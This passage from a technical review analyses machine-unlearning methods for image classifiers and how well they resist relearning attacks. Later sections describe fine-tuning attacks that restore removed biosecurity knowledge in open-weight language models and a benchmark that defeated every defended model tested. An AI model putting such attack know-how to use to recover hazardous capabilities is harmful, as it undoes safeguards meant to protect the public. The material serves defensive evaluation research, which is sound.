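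The batch-norm symmetry matters a good deal for ResNet-18, where a batch-norm layer follows every convolution. Weight Attenuation and Catastrophic Forgetting both shrink weights, so part of their measured distance may have no effect on what the network computes. Weight Dist Reg, which rewards distance, could in principle also increase it without changing what the network computes, by enlarging the weights that feed batch-norm layers. Larger weights might even look robust under attack, because a step of fixed size changes them proportionally less. Defenders can check for this by comparing the overall size of each layer's weights before and after unlearning, and by repeating the attack at a larger learning rate.

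Distance can still be useful for comparing ordinary unlearning methods, which do not deliberately rescale the weights. But a large distance cannot replace running the attack. Rescaling can also change how quickly a model learns, as the query-and-key experiment showed, so two models with identical outputs may respond differently to the same attack.

A better distance measure might avoid part of the problem. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, by Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, compares networks through the products of weights along each path from input to output. In the example above, the product is 1 both before and after rescaling, so the measured change is zero. The paper develops this measure for guarantees about generalisation, pruning and quantisation, but the measure could also show how much of an unlearned model's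 distance from its original weights is not due to rescaling.

### Symmetries as a defence against a different attacker

The same symmetries can be useful when the attacker holds both the original and the unlearned model. This could happen when unlearning is done on people's own devices and someone keeps the old version. The attacker then already has a model trained on the forgotten data, and wants to find out which examples the owner removed, or to reconstruct them.

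*WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) explains how a small weight change can reveal the forgotten data. Unlearning by gradient ascent moves the weights roughly along the gradient of the loss on the forgotten example, mixed with gradients from retained data. An attacker who subtracts one model's weights from the other's gets an approximation of that gradient. The attacker can then filter out much of the retained data's contribution and search for an image that would produce what remains.

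WARP hides this signal by adding a second movement to the weights, called teleportation. The main version moves the weights further from their original values and shrinks the gradients on forgotten examples, while restricting each layer's changes to directions that barely affect its outputs on retained data. An alternative version rescales ReLU units as in the example above.

Maheri and colleagues added the defence to six unlearning methods and tested whether an attacker with both CIFAR-10 models could tell forgotten images from unseen ones. They scored the attack by how often it ranked a forgotten image above an unseen one, where 0.5 is chance. The defence lowered the score from 0.659 to 0.533 for PGU, but only from 0.700 to 0.657 for SCRUB. In a separate test on ImageNet photographs, the attacker's reconstructions no longer showed meaningful features of the forgotten images when the rescaling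 version was used.

These results do not show that teleportation would stop a relearning attack. An attacker who compares two models relies on the difference between them, which unrelated movement can obscure. A relearning attack fine-tunes the unlearned model alone, and if that model still holds traces of the forgotten images, an exact rescaling preserves them. The main version of WARP does change how the model responds to forgotten examples, so it might slow relearning, but Maheri and colleagues leave its use against such attacks to future work.

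## Pushing the weights away: the penalty, noise and loss-barrier methods

Weight distance and loss barriers can be training objectives as well as measurements. Siddiqui and colleagues built three unlearning methods on this idea: Weight Dist Reg, Weight Distortion and CBFT. All three start from the original weights θ₀ and train for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001.

### Weight Dist Reg

Weight Dist Reg minimises

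L_R(θ) − λ‖θ − θ₀‖₂,

where L_R is the average loss on the retain set and λ sets how much a unit of distance is worth.

1. Save a frozen copy of θ₀ and start training from the same weights.
2. Draw a batch of retained images and compute the loss on it.
3. Compute the distance between the current weights and the saved copy.
4. Subtract λ times the distance from the loss, and take one optimiser step on the result.
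5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

The forgotten images appear nowhere in this procedure, so the owner of the animal classifier could delete the twenty photographs before starting.

At the first step, θ = θ₀ and the distance is zero. Its gradient is undefined there because the distance grows equally fast in every direction. An implementation that takes the square root of the summed squares will usually divide by zero and fill the weights with invalid numbers. Adding a tiny constant under the root avoids this, as does taking a few steps on the retain loss alone before switching on the penalty.

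Siddiqui and colleagues call the added term the Euclidean distance, which suggests the unsquared form above, but they do not write out the formula. They also give no value for λ and name an optimiser, Adam, only for the original training. Anyone reproducing their results should check the released code for these details.

At such a small learning rate, the choice of optimiser strongly affects how far the penalty can move the weights. The gradient of the penalty always has length λ. With λ = 0.1 and plain gradient descent, the penalty would move the weights by at most 0.1 × 0.00001 per step, or about 0.04 over the 38,700 steps of a full run. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so a weight with a small but consistent gradient can still move by nearly the full learning rate at every step. If all 11 million weights did so, the distance from the original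 weights would grow by about 0.033 per step and pass 10 within one epoch.

### What the penalty does near a minimum

This calculation is an illustration, not a result from the paper. The original model fits the retained images almost perfectly, so θ₀ lies close to a minimum of the retain loss. Near a minimum, moving a distance u in some direction raises the loss by about ½hu², where h is the curvature in that direction. The smaller h is, the flatter the loss is in that direction.

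If the weights can move along only one direction, Weight Dist Reg minimises ½hu² − λu. The slope is hu − λ, which is zero at u = λ/h. With λ = 0.1, the weights settle 0.01 away from their original values if h is 10, and 10 away if h is 0.01.

A network's weights can move in many directions, which all share a single reward. Setting the full gradient to zero gives hᵢuᵢ = λuᵢ/‖u‖ for each direction i. Any direction in which the weights have moved must therefore have curvature hᵢ = λ/‖u‖, so at any resting point all such directions have the same curvature h. The objective there equals −λ²/(2h), which is −0.0005 for the steep direction and −0.5 for the flat one. The flat direction gives the lower value, so the weights end up displaced by 10 along it and not at all along the steep one.

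At that resting point, the retain loss has risen by ½ × 0.01 × 10² = 0.5, which is a lot for a ten-class classifier, since uniform guessing gives a loss of about 2.3.

If an implementer squares the distance and subtracts (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² instead, the objective along each direction becomes ½(h − λ)u². With λ = 0.1, a direction where h is 10 gives 4.95u², and the weights return to where they started. Where h is 0.01, the objective is −0.045u², which keeps falling as the weights move away. In a real network they would keep moving until they reached steeper ground or the training ended. Without squaring, λ sets the reward per unit of distance, but with squaring it sets the curvature below which the weights move away, so a value tuned for one form is a poor guide to the right value for the other.

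Even the unsquared form has no resting point where the curvature is exactly zero, as it is for the batch-norm rescaling described earlier.

### Weight Distortion

Weight Distortion has no penalty and no λ.

1. Add an independent random number to every weight, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02.
2. Fine-tune on the retain set with the ordinary loss.

The noise moves the weights away from the original in one step, and fine-tuning then repairs the damage. The noise displaces the weights equally along steep and flat directions. Plain gradient descent on the retain loss then shrinks the displacement along each direction at a rate set by its curvature, h. Over 38,700 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, the displacement would fall to about 2% of its initial size where h is 10, but stay above 99% where h is 0.01. The repaired model therefore ends up near the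 original along steep directions but remains displaced along flat ones.

Noise of 0.02 is large for some layers and relatively mild for others. Kaiming initialisation, a common way to set a network's random starting weights, uses a standard deviation of √(2/d) for a layer whose units each have d inputs. The widest layers of ResNet-18 have 4,608 inputs per unit, which gives 0.021, so the noise there is about as large as the random starting weights would be. These layers hold nearly two-thirds of the network's weights. In early layers with 576 inputs per unit, the standard deviation is 0.059, so the same noise has a milder effect. On this view, Weight Distortion partially restarts the model, which then relearns from the retain set with a head start over a new model.

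Tran and Woo extend the restart by repeatedly mixing the current weights with randomly initialised ones, which they describe as weight decay combined with noise. If each mix were one-tenth random, the original weights' share would fall to 35% after ten mixes and to 1% after 44.

Noise is an old idea in unlearning. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares several methods, including Fisher forgetting, which adjusts the noise added to each weight according to how sensitive the model's outputs on the retain set are to that weight. This is more targeted than adding the same noise to every weight, but estimating the sensitivities is slow. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it took about 90% of the time needed to retrain from scratch, whereas simple fine-tuning took 6%.

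### Methods that move the weights indirectly

Several other methods were not designed to create distance but do so anyway. Siddiqui and colleagues count them as members of the same family.

Catastrophic Forgetting fine-tunes the model on the retain set with weight decay. It is named after the way models that learn one task after another can lose the earlier ones. Jia and colleagues explain that fine-tuning on retained data alone is meant to make the model lose what it learned from the forget set in the same way. Siddiqui and colleagues found that this failed without a regulariser, so the weight decay is essential. They set it to 0.001, ten times its value in the original training.

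Weight decay adds (δ/2)θ² to the loss for each weight. In the quadratic illustration, a weight that began at θ₀ settles at θ₀ × h/(h + δ). With δ = 0.001, the weight keeps 99.99% of its value when h is 10 and 91% when h is 0.01, and it shrinks to zero when h is zero.

How fast the weights reach these resting points depends on the optimiser, and the wrong choice can make the method useless. Plain gradient descent shrinks a weight by a fraction of 0.00001 × 0.001 per step, or 0.04% over the whole run. AdamW, a variant of Adam, applies weight decay in the same direct way and would give the same 0.04%. Ordinary Adam adds the decay to the gradient before rescaling it, so a weight that the retain set doesn't affect can shrink by nearly the full learning rate per step. Such a weight could fall from 0.02 to zero in about 2,000 steps. Siddiqui and colleagues measured a larger distance for Catastrophic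 Forgetting than for Weight Attenuation, which halves every weight. A 0.04% shrinkage is too small to explain that, so they probably used ordinary Adam for unlearning too.

L1 Sparse replaces the squares with absolute values, adding μ|θ| for each weight. This penalty pulls a weight towards zero with the same force however small the weight is. In the illustration, the weight moves a distance μ/h, or stops at zero if it gets there first. With μ = 0.001, a weight of 0.02 barely changes where h is 10, but becomes zero where h is 0.01.

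Jia and colleagues designed this method to make an unlearned model more closely resemble the retrained one, not to resist relearning. They first proved a bound on how far the unlearned weights can be from the retrained ones after gradient ascent on a network with some weights fixed at zero. The bound tightens as more weights are set to zero, because only the remaining ones can contribute to the error. Their experiments were consistent with this. On dense networks, fine-tuning was the least effective method they tried for forgetting a whole class, but it improved greatly once more than 90% of the weights were removed. At 99%, the models began to lose accuracy. The L1 penalty lets an owner push many weights towards zero during unlearning instead of pruning the network beforehand.

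Weight Dropout and Weight Attenuation each make one crude change to the weights before fine-tuning on the retain set. Weight Dropout zeroes a random 20% of the weights, which moves the model by about √0.2 = 0.45 times the length of its weight vector. Weight Attenuation halves every weight, which moves the model by 0.5 times that length. The measured distance from the original weights after fine-tuning is also larger for Weight Attenuation.

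In ResNet-18, though, halving every weight should leave the predicted classes almost unchanged once fine-tuning has updated the batch-norm averages. Batch-norm layers cancel the halving of the convolutions that feed them. Their own scale and shift are also halved, which shrinks the signals throughout the network equally. The final scores are roughly a quarter of their former size and in nearly the same order. The main effect is on the fine-tuning that follows, because an Adam step of a given size is now twice as large relative to the weights.

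### Which weights move

The table shows the quadratic illustration for a model with one steep and one flat direction. For weight decay and the L1 penalty, the assumed starting weight is 0.02.

| Method | Displacement where h = 10 | Displacement where h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance reward, λ = 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| Squared distance reward, λ = 0.1 | 0 | unlimited |
| Noise of 0.02, then fine-tuning | 0.0004 | 0.0199 |
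| Weight decay of 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.0018 |
| L1 penalty of 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

All five move the weights mainly where the retain loss is flat. In a simple case, flatness has a concrete meaning. For a unit that adds up weighted inputs and has a squared-error loss, the curvature for each weight is the average squared value of its input. A weight whose input is silent on every retained image therefore has a curvature of zero. (With the usual classification loss, curvature also shrinks as the model grows more confident, so a well-trained classifier can be flat even along weights that it uses.)

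Suppose the animal classifier has three such inputs. One responds to whiskers, one responds only to the poodle clipped like a lion, and one never responds to anything. The retained cat photographs keep the whisker weight in place, while the other two weights are equally free to move. Only the poodle weight stores anything about the withdrawn photographs, but Weight Dist Reg gives the same reward for moving either, because nothing in its penalty identifies the weights that hold the forgotten data.

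Rewarding distance also doesn't favour the right direction of change. If the poodle weight is 1 and a positive value means "dog", moving it to −9 destroys the memory and moving it to 11 strengthens it, but both are moves of 10. Weight decay and the L1 penalty at least pull the weight in a direction that weakens the memory.

A language-model experiment shows that a model's weights can move far from their original values with almost no forgetting. Chen and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 to the feed-forward layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. This moved the weights a distance of about 404, but accuracy on questions about cyberattacks only fell from 58.3% to 56.2%. When they then fine-tuned the model on retained data, its accuracy fell by another 2.7 points. The model would therefore pass a test based only on whether accuracy rises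 after an attack, even though it had forgotten almost nothing.

There is also an argument for changing weights that the retain set hardly uses. Chen and colleagues point out that the gradient for a weight in a linear layer is proportional to the input it receives. An attacker who fine-tunes only on retained cats and dogs cannot move the poodle weight, because its input is always zero. If unlearning has erased the memory there, the erasure will survive that attack. The protection weakens once the attacker has some forgotten images, because these activate the same inputs again.

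So the methods can work well when the network stores the forgotten data in weights it doesn't need for the retained data. That seems plausible for atypical images, which a network has to memorise separately, but it is an assumption, and the penalty does not make it true.

### CBFT

Of the three new methods, only CBFT uses the forgotten images. It adapts a technique that Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) originally developed in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* for models that have learned a shortcut.

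In one experiment, 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images contained a small box whose position indicated the correct class. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 2,500 images without boxes. To test whether it still relied on the box, they kept each box but replaced the picture behind it with a random one. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model still gave the class indicated by the box 83.4% of the time. After CBFT, it did so 8.75% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The researchers reasoned that two models tend to rely on different features when there is a loss barrier on the straight line between their weights, so creating a barrier should force the model to find new features.

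Siddiqui and colleagues' version for unlearning minimises

L_R(θ) − 0.001 × L_mid((θ₀ + θ)/2),

where L_mid is the loss on both retained and forgotten images.

1. Compute the retain loss and its gradient at the current weights θ.
2. Average θ and θ₀, put the averaged weights into the network, and compute the loss on retained and forgotten images.
3. If this midpoint loss is above 50, ignore it and use only the retain gradient.
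4. Otherwise, compute its gradient at the midpoint and halve it, because moving θ by some amount moves the midpoint by half as much. Multiply by 0.001 and subtract the result from the retain gradient.
5. Take an optimiser step and repeat.

At the start, the midpoint is the original model, so the barrier term acts as weak gradient ascent. It becomes a true barrier term only as the weights move apart.

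The cut-off is necessary because this loss has no upper limit, so the optimiser could otherwise keep raising the midpoint loss and neglect everything else. A loss of 50 is extreme, equivalent to giving the correct class a probability of about 2 in 10²². Lubana and colleagues aimed for a barrier loss of just 1. They also sampled random points along the line, concentrated around the middle, instead of always using the midpoint.

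The quadratic illustration suggests why CBFT moves the weights so little. If the midpoint loss has curvature g, a displacement of u raises it by ½g(u/2)² = gu²/8. Multiplied by 0.001, this increase outweighs the retain loss of ½hu² only if g is more than 4,000 times h. CBFT should therefore move the weights away from θ₀ mainly along directions that strongly affect the loss on the forgotten images and barely affect the loss on the retained ones. This push is better aimed than a reward for distance in any direction, but it is much weaker.

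Siddiqui and colleagues' description leaves out one term of the original method. This term pulled the model's average internal representations of each class, with and without the shortcut, closer together. When Lubana and colleagues removed it, some models learned to do the opposite of what the shortcut suggested. In one test, accuracy was 71.3% on images without the shortcut and 20.1% on images with it, so the model was still using the shortcut. An unlearned classifier could fail in a similar way, by predicting any class except dog for the poodle. Its owner can detect this by checking whether forget-set accuracy has fallen well below the retrained model's.

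### Using distance as a second phase

Weight Dist Reg and CBFT can also follow another unlearning method.

1. Unlearn the forget set with any method, such as SCRUB.
2. Start Weight Dist Reg or CBFT from the resulting weights, but keep the original θ₀ as the reference point.
3. Train on the retain set as before, adding the forget set at the midpoint for CBFT.
4. Run the relearning attack on the final model.

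In step 2, Siddiqui and colleagues measure distance from the model's weights before unlearning. If SCRUB had moved a weight from 1 to 0.9 and the penalty measured distance from 0.9, returning to the original value of 1 would count as progress.

Starting from an unlearned model may also help direct the penalty, which does not itself target the forgotten data. The penalty pushes the weights away from θ₀ along whatever displacement they already have. When Weight Dist Reg starts from the original model, the first few batches of retained images set that displacement more or less by accident. After SCRUB, the displacement comes from a method that was acting on the forgotten images, and the penalty initially extends it. This is an inference from the gradient that Siddiqui and colleagues did not test.

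They took the two-phase design from TAR, a defence other researchers had developed for language models. TAR starts with an unlearned model and repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack on it. It then adjusts the weights so that the model's predictions after the simulated attack are as uncertain as possible, while a further term keeps its internal representations close to those of the unlearned model. In the image classifiers, TAR added no resistance, whereas Weight Dist Reg and CBFT made SCRUB and Circuit Breakers much more resistant. These two methods added little when applied after Weight Distortion, which already resisted well.

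TAR was also the slowest method, taking about nine hours. Even with the faster methods, two full phases take longer than retraining one of these classifiers, so the procedure is practical only if much shorter phases also work.

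## How well the methods resist recovery, and what accuracy they cost

In Siddiqui and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg resisted relearning much better than the older methods. They published most of the results as plots, but give exact figures for Weight Distortion and for Catastrophic Forgetting, one of the stronger older methods. Fine-tuning on only the retained images raised accuracy on the forgotten airplanes from 45.8% to 58.6% after Weight Distortion, and from 41.8% to 66.1% after Catastrophic Forgetting. After SCRUB, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

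By the strict definition, neither Weight Distortion nor Catastrophic Forgetting is tamper resistant. The retrained model stayed just under 50% under the same attack, so the attacker recovered at least eight points more from the Weight Distortion model and at least sixteen more from the Catastrophic Forgetting model.

A longer attack might recover more. Siddiqui and colleagues tracked accuracy throughout the ten epochs and found that further training barely affected the most stable methods, which they take as a sign that extra time would not help an attacker much. They also ran a 300-epoch attack, but they show results only for SCRUB, NegGrad+, Circuit Breakers and the retrained model, so it is unknown how well Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg would resist it.

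Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg again did best when the forgotten images came from all ten classes, so their advantage is not limited to airplanes.

### CBFT on CIFAR-100

Siddiqui and colleagues do not explain why CBFT resisted recovery well on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 result is based on fewer images, since the forget set was only 50 photographs, a tenth of the 500 training images in the apple class. If the attacker holds ten of them, at most 40 remain for scoring, and each is worth at least 2.5 percentage points. The change from weak to strong resistance is probably too large to result from which photographs the researchers scored, but it could still depend on the settings. The weight of 0.001 on CBFT's barrier term may suit a problem with 100 classes better than one with ten. Trying several weights on both datasets would show whether the difference comes from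 the method or the setting.

### Imagenette

The Imagenette experiment covers only four models. The table shows the percentage of images that each classified correctly.

| Model | Forgotten images, before the attack | Forgotten images, after fine-tuning on retained images | Forgotten images, after adding 10 of them to the attack | Test images, before the attack | Test images, after fine-tuning on retained images |
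|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 67.5 | 63.5 | 64.2 | 87.3 | 86.4 |
| SCRUB | 85.7 | 93.4 | 94.2 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| Weight Distortion | 74.0 | 78.9 | 81.1 | 83.2 | 84.7 |
| Weight Dist Reg | 84.4 | 73.9 | 75.8 | 83.7 | 84.3 |

After fine-tuning on retained images, SCRUB was 30 points above the retrained model, Weight Distortion 15 and Weight Dist Reg 10. Weight Dist Reg is the best of the three unlearning methods on this comparison because it stayed closest to the retrained model.

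But before the attack, Weight Dist Reg still classified 84.4% of the forgotten images correctly, almost as many as SCRUB and 17 points more than the retrained model. It had forgotten little, so the attack had little to reverse. The attack lowered its accuracy on these images by more than ten points, possibly because the penalty had moved the weights far enough for ordinary fine-tuning to take them into a new valley of the loss landscape instead of back to the old one.

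Without any fine-tuning, the Weight Dist Reg model has 84.4% accuracy on the forgotten images, which is higher than the Weight Distortion model reached even after an attack that used ten of those images. Weight Distortion therefore did better here at limiting what anyone can get out of the released model, but comparing models only after an attack hides this.

Siddiqui and colleagues' text is more favourable to Weight Dist Reg than their table. In the text, they write that the retrained model's accuracy after the attack was close to 50%, and that the unlearned models, except for Weight Dist Reg, were significantly higher. In the table, the retrained model's accuracy is 63.5%, and Weight Dist Reg's is ten points higher.

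The researchers apparently scored only 77 forgotten images, since all four accuracies on those images in the table before the attack are whole multiples of 1/77. After the attack, SCRUB differs from the retrained model by about 23 images, and Weight Dist Reg differs from it by about eight. Weight Dist Reg and Weight Distortion differ by four images, which is too few to rank the two new methods.

### The second phase, and whether TAR had a fair test

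Weight Dist Reg and CBFT strengthened SCRUB and Circuit Breakers when applied as a second phase. The gain must come from the terms that push the model away from its original weights, not from the extra training, because ordinary fine-tuning on retained images is the attack itself and restores accuracy on the forgotten images. CBFT helped here despite its weak results on CIFAR-10 when used alone.

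TAR's failure is surprising because the method, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, had worked well in language models. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) applied it to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tried 26 fine-tuning attacks. After an attack, accuracy on biosecurity questions averaged 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU and 25% for guessing.

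Those results depended heavily on which attacks TAR simulated during training. Tamirisa and colleagues found that protection lasted longer when they lengthened the simulated attacks from 8 steps to as many as 64. Early versions of the defence failed when an attacker combined retained and forgotten data in successive stages. Adding this kind of attack to the simulations cut accuracy after the real attack from 58.7% to 29.7%. An attack with a learning rate a tenth of the lowest one simulated still brought accuracy back to about 60%.

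Siddiqui and colleagues name the layers whose representations TAR had to preserve, but they don't report the length or learning rate of their simulated attacks, or the weight they gave the resistance term. They chose each method's settings to balance test accuracy and forget-set accuracy, but report no search over the settings that mattered most to Tamirisa and colleagues. Their real attack ran for about 3,870 steps, mostly or entirely on retained images. If the simulated attacks were short or used mainly forgotten images, TAR was trained to resist attacks unlike the real one.

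The task may also suit TAR poorly. The language model had to forget a whole subject, so TAR could make it uncertain about everything in that subject. The classifier has to forget 500 airplane images while staying confident about the 4,500 retained images in the same class.

The comparison therefore shows that TAR does not carry over to image classifiers without careful tuning, and leaves open whether careful tuning would make it work. Even a well-tuned version might not be secure. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the most damaging attack on each of 21 language models, including a Llama model that TAR's developers had defended and released, and found an effective attack on every model.

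### What resistance costs

The most resistant methods had the lowest test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the classifier scored 86.0% on test images after Weight Distortion and 88.2% after Catastrophic Forgetting, compared with 93.8% for a model that had barely changed from the original. Removing 1% of the training data with Weight Distortion more than doubled the error rate, from about 6% to 14%.

The attack restored some of the lost test accuracy, raising it to 89.6% for Weight Distortion and 92.8% for Catastrophic Forgetting. The gain for Weight Distortion is odd, because that method had already fine-tuned on the same images at the same learning rate for 100 epochs, and ten more should not have added nearly four points. Siddiqui and colleagues do not discuss it. They may have run or scored the two phases differently, in which case the measured loss of accuracy could be partly an artefact.

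The methods lost less accuracy on Imagenette. Before the attack, Weight Dist Reg was 3.6 points below the retrained model on test images and Weight Distortion was 4.2 points below. After the attack, the differences were about two points. The figures from before the attack matter more to the owner because they describe the model that customers will use.

Harder forgetting tasks seem to lower test accuracy more. In the plots for CIFAR-10, the test accuracy axis extends down to about 80% when the forgotten images are all airplanes, and to about 70% when they come from every class. For CIFAR-100, it extends down to about 25%. *CoUn* (2025) reports that ResNet-18 can keep a test accuracy of about 75% on CIFAR-100 after unlearning, so at least one method in the plot appears to have severely reduced accuracy.

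A model can also appear resistant to recovery only because its accuracy is low. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that overwriting a model with noise would make it very tamper resistant but useless, and Weight Distortion is a mild version of this, followed by repairs. Chen and colleagues do not count a model as robust if its performance has collapsed. A fair comparison would adjust the strength of each method until all of them reach the same test accuracy, then attack them. Without such a comparison, the choice between Weight Distortion and Catastrophic Forgetting depends on whether resistance or accuracy matters more. After the attack, Weight Distortion had regained 7.5 fewer points of accuracy on the forgotten images than Catastrophic Forgetting, but its test accuracy was 3.2 points lower.

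TAR causes a similar loss of accuracy in language models, averaging 10.6 points on retained subjects across three kinds of hazardous knowledge. Changing the weight on its resistance term adjusts the balance between resistance and accuracy on retained subjects. Raising this weight from 1 to 4 in the biosecurity experiment cut accuracy after an attack from 39.9% to 35.2%, but also cut accuracy on retained subjects from 62.5% to 54.7%.

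The retrained model's results suggest that the conflict between resistance and accuracy is less fundamental than Siddiqui and colleagues imply by calling it a "fundamental tension". On Imagenette, before the attack, this model had both the highest test accuracy and the lowest accuracy on forgotten images, and the attack recovered nothing from it. Weights that are both accurate and resistant therefore exist, and the loss of accuracy comes from how current methods search for them. For instance, adding equal noise to every weight damages the weights used to recognise an ordinary cat along with those that encode the memorised poodle, and the later fine-tuning may not repair all the damage.

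### How far to trust single runs

Siddiqui and colleagues' single runs don't show how much the results vary, but *CoUn* gives a rough idea. It reports repeated runs of several unlearning methods with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in which test accuracy typically varied by only two or three tenths of a point. Weight Distortion's eight-point drop in accuracy is far outside that range. Its advantage of about 40 points over SCRUB on the forgotten airplanes after the attack is also too large to be noise.

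Showing that a method resists recovery takes more repeated tests than showing that it fails, because one successful attack is enough to show that a model is vulnerable, while an unsuccessful one may have failed by chance. In TAR's first release, a software library replaced the researchers' chosen random seeds with a default value, so some of the test attacks shuffled their data in the same orders that TAR had trained against. After correcting the error, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack five times with the data in different orders. The defence held for the first 500 steps every time, but results varied after that.

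Repeating the attack on the same unlearned model would take little compute, since the attack needs only about a tenth as many epochs as the unlearning. Varying the attack's strength would also help. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* compares methods at six attack strengths, so a defence is less likely to look good only because it suits one particular attack.

Weight Dist Reg lost its resistance to recovery when Siddiqui and colleagues moved to the larger ResNet-34 without changing any settings. Results from one network may therefore not carry over to others, even if they are repeated over many runs.

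## Choosing hyperparameters, and how a bad choice shows

Siddiqui and colleagues also tested ResNet-34, a deeper network with about 21 million weights, compared with 11 million in ResNet-18. They again used atypical CIFAR-10 airplanes as the forget set and kept the settings they had chosen for ResNet-18. Weight Dist Reg had been the most resistant method on ResNet-18, but on ResNet-34 a relearning attack recovered the forgotten airplanes.

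Siddiqui and colleagues attribute the leading method's failure on ResNet-34 to its hyperparameters, which they say need tuning for the larger number of weights. They did not retune them, so it is unknown whether a better λ would have restored the resistance. In the main text, they call the ResNet-34 results consistent with the rest. This fairly describes the overall pattern, since the plots still separate resistant methods from fragile ones, but a reader who skips the appendix won't learn that the leading method failed.

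The appendix also contradicts itself. Shortly after reporting that Weight Dist Reg became susceptible, the researchers write that Catastrophic Forgetting and Weight Dist Reg were both highly robust. The second name is probably a slip for Weight Distortion, because they describe the failure in some detail and suggest a cause, whereas the contrary claim is a single closing sentence. That sentence appears in both the first version, from May 2025, and the NeurIPS paper. Siddiqui and colleagues posted a revision in January 2026, and its wording is worth checking for anyone relying on the ResNet-34 result.

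### A model that lost too little accuracy

On ResNet-18, Weight Dist Reg consistently produced low accuracy on both test images and forgotten ones. On ResNet-34, both accuracies were much higher, which the researchers take as a sign of unsuitable hyperparameters.

Unexpectedly high test accuracy suggests that the penalty had little effect, because the methods that moved the weights farthest on CIFAR-10 also lost the most test accuracy. An owner can check this in seconds by computing the typical change per weight. If it is 0.02 on the small network and 0.005 on the large one, the setting did not carry over from the small network to the large one.

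The warning sign of a bad choice is that the method behaves very differently from how it did on a network where it worked. Accuracy alone isn't enough to identify a bad choice, because the retrained model is both accurate and resistant to recovery.

### Why λ may not suit a larger network

One possible explanation, which Siddiqui and colleagues did not test, is that the penalty spreads a fixed total push over more weights. If it uses the unsquared distance, its gradient has length λ however many weights there are. With N weights, the typical push on each is

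λ/√N.

With λ = 0.1, the typical push on each weight (λ divided by the square root of the number of weights) is 0.000030 on ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, and 0.000022 on ResNet-34, which has about 21 million. Multiplying λ by √(21/11), or about 1.38, would make up for this fall of about 28%. For a language model with 8 billion weights, λ would need to be about 27 times its ResNet-18 value.

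The other methods' results fit this explanation. Weight decay shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, and Weight Distortion adds noise of 0.02 to every weight, so neither effect weakens as the network grows. Catastrophic Forgetting, which relies on weight decay, stayed resistant on ResNet-34, and so did Weight Distortion, if the contradictory sentence was meant to name it.

But a 28% change could turn a resistant model into a susceptible one only if the ResNet-18 setting was already close to failing. The explanation also fails if the code squares the distance, because the push on each weight then depends only on how far that weight has moved. A simple test would be to rerun ResNet-34 with λ multiplied by 1.38, 3 and 10. If resistance returned only at the largest value, something besides the number of weights would have to be responsible.

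Weight Distortion also has a scaling problem, because a fixed amount of noise is larger relative to the weights in wider layers. If a network's widest layers were twice as wide as ResNet-18's, Kaiming initialisation would give them random weights with a typical size of about 0.015 instead of 0.021. Noise of 0.02 would then be a third larger than the starting weights instead of slightly smaller. Testing on ResNet-34 would not show this, because its layers are as wide as ResNet-18's. Setting the noise as a fraction of each layer's typical weight size would be safer than copying 0.02.

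Tran and Woo repeatedly mix random noise into the weights. The noise has variance 2/d, where d is the dimension, but the share of noise in each mix has to be chosen together with the number of steps. Apart from what the training gradients rebuild, a share of 0.1% would shrink the original weights to 37% of their original size after 1,000 steps and to practically nothing after 38,700. The random parts also partly cancel one another and, at this share, settle at about 2% of the size of a fresh random draw, so the method acts mainly as strong weight decay.

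### How long unlearning has to run

Siddiqui and colleagues varied the number of unlearning epochs for two methods and kept the other settings fixed. They then attacked each model by fine-tuning it only on retained images. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each model classified correctly.

| Method | Unlearning epochs | Forgotten images, before the attack | Forgotten images, after the attack | Test images, before the attack | Test images, after the attack |
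|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 1 | 100.0 | 99.99 | 93.8 | 93.7 |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 3 | 100.0 | 99.99 | 93.4 | 93.7 |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 10 | 94.5 | 99.3 | 92.5 | 93.4 |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 30 | 77.8 | 93.6 | 91.7 | 93.2 |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 50 | 60.0 | 82.2 | 90.3 | 93.1 |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 100 | 41.8 | 66.1 | 88.2 | 92.8 |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5 | 61.1 | 84.5 | 90.1 |
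| Weight Distortion | 3 | 49.0 | 61.7 | 86.2 | 90.1 |
| Weight Distortion | 10 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 86.3 | 89.9 |
| Weight Distortion | 30 | 53.3 | 60.7 | 86.3 | 89.6 |
| Weight Distortion | 50 | 50.5 | 59.6 | 86.3 | 89.4 |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8 | 58.6 | 86.0 | 89.6 |

One epoch of Weight Distortion resists the recovery attack nearly as well as a hundred epochs. Across the six epoch budgets, the model's accuracy on forgotten images after the attack varies by only three points, too little to mean much with about 400 images and one run per budget. Test accuracy before the attack stops improving after about three epochs, so an owner gains little by training longer. One epoch takes about a minute and a half, compared with about three hours for retraining, so the objection that unlearning takes as long as retraining doesn't apply to this method.

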